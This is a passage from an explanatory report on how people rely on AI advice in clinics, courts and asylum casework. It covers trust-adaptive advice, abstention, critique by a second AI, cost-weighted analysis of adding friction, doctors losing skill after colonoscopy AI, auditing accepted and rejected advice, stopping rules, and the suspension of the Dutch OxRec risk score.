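The researchers repeated the test with lay people and a real LLM, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group.

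| | Ordinary advice | Trust-adaptive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In the experiments on supporting arguments, only participants who saw an argument had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice. A group that had the same wait but saw no argument would have separated the effect of the wait from the effect of the argument.

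The larger obstacle is measuring how much users trust a deployed system. Participants reported their trust after every question, which a busy doctor would soon stop doing. Estimates inferred from past interactions had a correlation of at most about 0.51 with reported trust, and detected low and high trust poorly. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so their trust could respond to the AI's performance, whereas a patient taking tablets to prevent a stroke gets no such feedback.

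This approach also raises an ethical problem, because a doctor with low trust sees only arguments for the advice, although her doubts may be justified, while one with high trust sees only arguments against it, even if the AI is much better than she is at the task. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that such a system could manipulate people, and they recommend telling users that it is estimating their trust. Showing everyone the best argument on each side would be more honest, but explanations worked less well when they were shown constantly, which suggests that people would attend less to these arguments.

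### Abstention

A system can withhold advice when its confidence is low and refer the case to a person. This protects users from the system's most doubtful answers without requiring them to interpret a confidence percentage.

Whether a referral improves the decision depends on who receives the case. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes research in which displaying an AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases in which its confidence was low. Referrals could easily fail for the same reason. Suppose a clinic's system refers its 100 least certain cases out of 1,000, and that a nurse using its advice would have got 55 of them right. If the nurse also gets 55 right without advice, referring the cases to the nurse does not improve accuracy. If a specialist gets 80 right, accuracy over all 1,000 cases rises by 2.5 percentage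 points, but this takes 100 specialist consultations.

Abstention also can't catch an error that the system makes with high confidence. In Steyvers and colleagues' tests, the model's internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only about three times in four. Any confidence threshold would therefore withhold some right answers and let through some wrong ones. Users may be less careful with the advice that remains, because they assume the system has already removed the difficult cases.

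People can also decide when to switch a system off. In the trivia tournament, teams could stop an AI from answering certain questions on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more points this way than they would have with the AI always active, but they usually stopped it only after it had lost them points. The teams saw the AI's mistakes at once, whereas a clinic might take years to learn that it should have switched a system off.

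None of this evidence shows what happens when a system refers real patients or claimants to a person. A trial would need to follow the referred cases to a final decision, since a patient who waits three weeks for a specialist may be worse off than one who received imperfect advice immediately.

### Critique

A second AI system can look for mistakes in the first one's advice and argue against it, so the user doesn't have to think of every objection herself. The experiments on counter-arguments and the earlier study of two AI advisers debating factual claims suggest that hearing opposing arguments can help people reject wrong answers.

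However, a second system may make things worse if it agrees with the user's mistake. In the trivia tournament, teams saw answers from two AI systems. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases, apparently because the agreement confirmed what the players already believed. Strong teams were particularly prone to this.

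Adding a second opinion without deciding its purpose would be risky. A critic that always makes the best case against the advice can't falsely reassure users by agreeing when the advice is wrong. But it will also attack correct advice, and a persuasive critic could talk a patient out of tablets she needs. The critic should point to something the user can check, such as a drug interaction or a sentence in the file, and tests of the critic should count how often users abandon correct advice as well as how often they catch wrong advice.

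A critic may also miss the errors that matter most. Srinivasan and Thomason produced counter-arguments by having Llama 3.1 answer each question ten times and using the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer. If all ten attempts reached the same wrong answer, there was no counter-argument to show. Using a different model would help only if it made different mistakes.

### When friction is worth its cost

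Most of these methods affect how users respond to both right and wrong advice, so an organisation has to decide how many missed benefits it will accept for each harm avoided. In the 1,000 invented cases, the user adopts right advice in 100 cases out of 200 and resists wrong advice in 70 out of 100. Suppose a forced pause makes her more cautious, and she now resists wrong advice in 90 cases but adopts right advice in only 80.

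With the pause, she makes 10 errors of over-reliance instead of 30, and 120 of under-reliance instead of 100. Her accuracy stays at 82%, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would show no effect. If each error of over-reliance counts as 5 and each error of under-reliance as 1, the weighted total falls from 250 (30 × 5 + 100) to 170 (10 × 5 + 120).

If she ignored the AI, her total loss would be 200, because she would miss the benefit in all 200 cases where only the AI is right. The advice is therefore better than no advice only with the pause, even though it raises her accuracy from 75% to 82% without it.

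| Cost of over-reliance, relative to under-reliance | Always follow the AI | Advice without a pause | Advice with a pause | Ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 130 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 160 | 140 | 200 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 170 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 400 | 220 | 200 |

The pause is the best of the four options when over-reliance is between about 1.3 and 8 times as bad as under-reliance. Below that range, she should always follow the AI, and above it, she should ignore the AI. The table leaves out the time the pause takes and the 50 cases that she and the AI both get wrong, which add the same amount to every column.

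The pause helps because it makes her more selective. Without it, she switches to the AI's answer in 130 cases and is right in 100 of them (77%). With it, she switches in 90 and is right in 80 (89%). If a wrong switch does five times as much harm as a right one does good, at least 83% of her switches must be right for her to break even, by the formula used earlier for reasonable refusals. If the pause made her refuse right and wrong advice in equal proportion, 77% of her switches would still be right, and she would still do better to ignore the AI.

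An organisation can't assume that a pause will have these effects, but it can test for them. It needs to write down before the test how bad it considers each kind of error, then measure how often people rely on the advice with and without the pause.

### Choosing a method for a patient, a judge and a caseworker

No study has compared all these methods on the same real decision. Fike and colleagues found only six eligible studies for their review of trust in AI under risk, and they call for direct comparisons of designs such as confidence displays and disagreement prompts. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, found that different ways of showing uncertainty varied in their effects on trust and reliance. The choices below are therefore proposals to test.

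A sensible starting point for a patient chatbot is to give short answers, with a supporting sentence from a source and a clear statement of what information is missing. Whether it should ask questions before giving advice depends on the advice. If a woman with a sudden headache is about to go to hospital and the chatbot's answer would reassure her, it should first ask about the signs of a bleed and send her to a doctor if any are present or she is unsure. If its answer is to call an ambulance, it should say so immediately, because any delay could be fatal. For a patient considering tablets to prevent a stroke, the chatbot can state its confidence in its estimate of how much they reduce the risk, but not in a choice that also depends on how much she minds the side effects. Researchers have tested expressions of doubt in answers to medical questions, but not whether they help patients make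 better decisions about years of treatment.

A judge should record a provisional decision and her reasons before seeing a risk score. The court could then show her how many local defendants released with that score missed court or committed new crimes, and warn her that the figures exclude defendants whom judges detained. If needless detention is the worse error, the court could require a pause or a written reason only when the judge switches from release to detention. It should avoid advice that adapts to the judge's level of trust, because two defendants with the same record could face different arguments depending on her mood. The defence lawyer can already act as a critic of the score if he sees it and the facts behind it. Whether these steps would reduce wrongful detention is untested, and it would be hard to measure because courts can't observe what detained defendants would have done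 if released.

A caseworker reading a summary of an asylum interview needs help finding what it leaves out, and a confidence score would do little to help with that. She could read the transcript and note the main facts before opening the summary, but this could use up much of the time that the summaries save. Alternatively, each statement in the summary could link to the transcript, and a second system could search for important facts the summary omits. That would be quicker, but both systems might overlook the same passage, and the caseworker might stop reading the transcript because she trusted the second system to find everything. The test with invented transcripts proposed earlier for the Home Office would show which option works better before either affects a claimant.

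## Monitoring accuracy and trust after release

A test before launch covers one version of a system, used by one group of people on the cases that were common at the time. All of these can change. When Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, clinics filled the free appointments from their waiting lists and soon had a different mix of patients. An organisation can also keep using a tool when the evidence for it is old. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a February 2026 report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, the probation service uses a score for male sex offenders that researchers validated on Dutch data from 1995–2002.

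Suppliers update their models, and a hospital that uses a chatbot over the internet may get a new version without installing anything. Users also change how they work. A doctor who checks every suggestion in the first week may check very few after six months without seeing a mistake, and she may get worse at the task she has handed over.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some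 examinations without it.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less attentive when the software was off. But they compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes could explain the drop in detection. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection and doubts that doctors with over 27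 years' experience would lose a skill in three months.

The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age group and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably affected the result. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find. Detection fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, perhaps because their earlier results had been unusually good by chance.

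In the second period, detection with the software on was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the software arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would easily explain this, because it would affect examinations with and without AI. Another explanation, from Budzyń and colleagues, is that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse through using it.

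A later Norwegian study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors found one in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9% before. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without AI were about the same at the end as at the start.

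This study had no comparison group either, so improvement through ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it. A habit of waiting for the software's marks might fade once the marks are gone. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Loss of skill is therefore a risk to monitor, but nobody yet knows how common it is.

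van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the Polish study's title, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling practice with the AI off. A hospital would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each before the software arrived, so a hospital would have to pool its doctors' results.

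### What to record

| Record | What it lets the organisation do |
|---|---|
| The advice, with the date and software version | Find everyone who received advice from a faulty version |
| The user's first judgement | Calculate both reliance rates |
| The final decision | See whether the user switched |
| The reason for any override | Tell missing information from distrust or lack of time |
| The later outcome | Check the advice and the decision |

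Asking staff for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice takes time and can affect the decision, so an organisation could ask in a random tenth of cases. It should also keep the reasons staff give for overriding the advice out of their appraisals, because people who expect to be punished will write whatever protects them. When a patient uses a chatbot at home, the organisation can learn what she decided only by asking her later.

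### Auditing accepted and rejected advice

Doctors often get no feedback on advice they reject, as in the earlier example of the moles. A clinic can get some of this feedback by choosing cases at random from those where the doctor rejected the advice, and inviting the patients back for a second examination. The examiner should not know what the AI or the first doctor concluded. The choice should be random because a clinic that reviewed only complaints would see an unusual set of cases and miss patients who don't know that anything went wrong.

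Suppose a clinic's AI answers a yes/no question in 10,000 cases. Users accept the answer in 9,000 and reject it in 1,000, and the clinic audits 250 cases from each group.

| | Accepted advice | Rejected advice |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Audited cases | 250 | 250 |
| Advice found to be wrong | 5 (2%) | 150 (60%) |
| Estimated wrong advice in all cases | 180 | 600 |

The AI was therefore wrong in about 780 cases, or 7.8%. A clinic that audited only accepted advice would have estimated the error rate at 2%, and one that combined the two samples without allowing for the different sizes of the groups they came from would have estimated it at 31% (155 of 500). The audit also shows that users were right in 60% of overrides but rejected about 400 correct answers. These estimates are rough. Because the sample of accepted advice contained only five errors, the true number among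 the 9,000 cases where users accepted the advice could plausibly be from about 60 to 410.

A clinic should show each user what happened in the cases where she rejected the AI's advice, since she can't learn from results that only managers see. Courts can't audit detention decisions this way without releasing people to see what they do.

### How trust changes after errors and corrections

Users also react to mistakes they see, and may not give an AI credit for catching one. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested this with 157 adults who planned a term's courses with a simulated university adviser. For some participants, the adviser at first missed that a chosen course was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book or by asking an AI to check, or an AI that automatically monitored the conversation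 flagged it. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

Without AI, participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness at about 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the ratings were 83 and 67. The drop was smaller with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants trusted the AI no more when it had caught a mistake than when there was no mistake to catch.

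The experiment compares groups of people after a single conversation, so it can't show how one person's trust develops over months. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which trust fell sharply after an obvious error and partly recovered after later corrections. The AI in their experiment was also never wrong, and the task involved a timetable, which matters less than a diagnosis. Still, the result points to a risk for hospitals whose AI corrects doctors in front of patients. The corrections may make care safer but lower patients' trust in their doctors, and doctors who notice this may avoid the AI.

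An organisation can track trust after release by plotting the two reliance rates each month and marking the dates of known errors, corrections and updates. In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier to define reliance, the user adopts correct advice in 100 of the 200 cases where only the AI is right. If news of one bad error reduces that number to 70 while the AI's accuracy stays the same, she makes 30 more mistakes, unless she gets better at resisting wrong advice. The organisation should then explain what went wrong and which kinds of case it affected, so that she can be more careful with those cases without distrusting the advice on others.

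### A stopping rule

As with the test before launch, an organisation should decide in advance how many errors would lead it to suspend the system. Suppose a clinic accepts serious errors in 1% of cases. It audits 500 cases chosen at random from all the advice the system gives, and suspends the system if it finds 11 or more serious errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding at least 11 errors is

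P(X ≥ 11) = sum from k = 11 to 500 of C(500, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where X is the number of errors and C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 500. At a rate of 1%, the clinic should find about five errors, and chance alone will produce 11 or more in about 1.3% of audits. If the rate has risen to 3%, it should find about 15, and the rule will catch the rise 89% of the time.

| Suspend at | Chance of suspending if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 3% |
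|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | 13% | 78% | 98% |
| 11 errors | 1.3% | 42% | 89% |
| 14 errors | 0.1% | 13% | 64% |

With a limit of 11, a single audit would miss a doubling of the error rate more often than not. A clinic that considers missed errors much worse than an unnecessary pause could set the limit at eight, but with monthly audits it would then suspend a system that is working properly every seven or eight months on average. Even with a limit of 11, twelve monthly audits have about a 15% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The clinic could reduce the disruption by running a second audit within days at eight errors and suspending the system at 11.

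If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, a true rate of 3% looks like 1.5%, and the chance of suspension falls from 89% to about 14%. The clinic can check its reviewers by slipping in cases with known errors. It also shouldn't wait for 11 errors if one reveals a fault that affects everyone, such as a program that reads kidney results in the wrong units.

### When the outcome is ten years away

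The rule does not work for errors that nobody can recognise yet. Suppose a chatbot advises 10,000 people a year on blood-pressure tablets, and its bad advice causes serious harm to 3% of them ten years later. By the time the clinic could count the first cases, 3,000 people would have received harmful advice, and the clinic would long since have replaced the version that gave it.

The clinic can apply the same limit to errors it can see now. Reviewers can count how often the chatbot misstates a trial result, overlooks kidney disease or fails to ask about fainting. They can also count early harms, such as falls and kidney damage in the first three months. Blood pressure is also worth tracking, though it is only a proxy for strokes.

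Changes in the advice can also serve as a warning. Each month, the clinic can give the chatbot the same 200 invented patient cases and compare its answers with last month's. If the share of patients for whom it recommends tablets rises from 40% to 55%, someone should find out why, even though neither figure is known to be right. The clinic should also investigate when its real patients change, for example when their average age rises. None of these signals would reveal an error that the chatbot shares with current medical opinion, so the clinic should also keep its records long enough to link them to strokes and deaths, and review the advice whenever a major trial reports its results.

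### Suspending a system

A fault in a risk score can last a long time when nobody checks for it, as happened with OxRec at the Dutch probation service. Probation staff, who advise prosecutors and judges, had used OxRec since 2018 to help estimate whether a person would reoffend. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* concludes that it had never worked correctly. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people not in prison, so the software underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for the others. They had also entered the value for drug problems as 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

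The inspectors used a computer simulation to estimate that a correct version would have put about 21% of cases in a different risk category for general reoffending, usually a higher one. People rated too low had no reason to complain, so complaints would have been a poor way to find the fault. The formula was public, and checking twenty cases by hand would very probably have exposed the swap before anyone used the software. An internal podcast told staff that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

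The inspectors gave the service's directors their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, about seven months after the warning. Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to Parliament from the responsible minister, explains that pausing the tool responsibly took careful preparation. Staff went back to assessing people with a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, with safeguards such as a check by a colleague. The service plans to use OxRec again after checking all the software and making the inspectors' other recommended improvements.

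According to the letter, nobody can establish afterwards whether the wrong scores changed anyone's advice, because the staff's judgement can't be reconstructed. A record of what each officer thought before seeing the score would have allowed an estimate. The letter also includes no plan to contact the people who received a wrong score.

To be able to suspend a system faster, an organisation should name someone who can switch it off the same day and who doesn't answer to the manager whose targets depend on it. Any user should be able to stop relying on the system in her own case and report a suspected fault directly to that person. Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it, and should require agreement from someone who did not build or buy it. The organisation also needs a way of working without the system, and should practise this at least once a year, partly because staff who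 have lost the skill to do the task themselves can't take over safely.

After a suspension, the organisation should use its records to find everyone who received advice from the faulty version. If it has kept the inputs, it can run them through a corrected version and start with the people whose results change. It should tell each person, in plain language, what was wrong, whether it could have affected the decision and how to get the decision reviewed, including any legal right to challenge it. If the user and the person the decision is about are different people, it should tell both. If the fault could be causing harm now, such as a wrong dose, it should warn them without waiting for the investigation to finish.

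### After a model update

The inspectors recommended checking OxRec's software again after every change, and the same rule suits any system that gives advice. Before an update is released, the organisation should run the old and new versions on the same cases and have someone examine those where the answers differ. A version that corrects 30 old errors and introduces 20 new ones makes fewer errors overall, but users have had no chance to learn where the new ones are.

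How much testing an update needs depends on what it changes. A corrected spelling needs almost none. If answers have become longer or more confident, the organisation should repeat the test with users, since people may rely on the advice differently even if its accuracy is the same. If the system can do a new task or act more freely, it needs the same evidence as a new use. Contracts should require suppliers to give notice of updates and keep the old version available so the organisation can return to it. The count of audited errors should also restart at zero, because 400 error-free cases from the old version are little evidence of the new one's accuracy.
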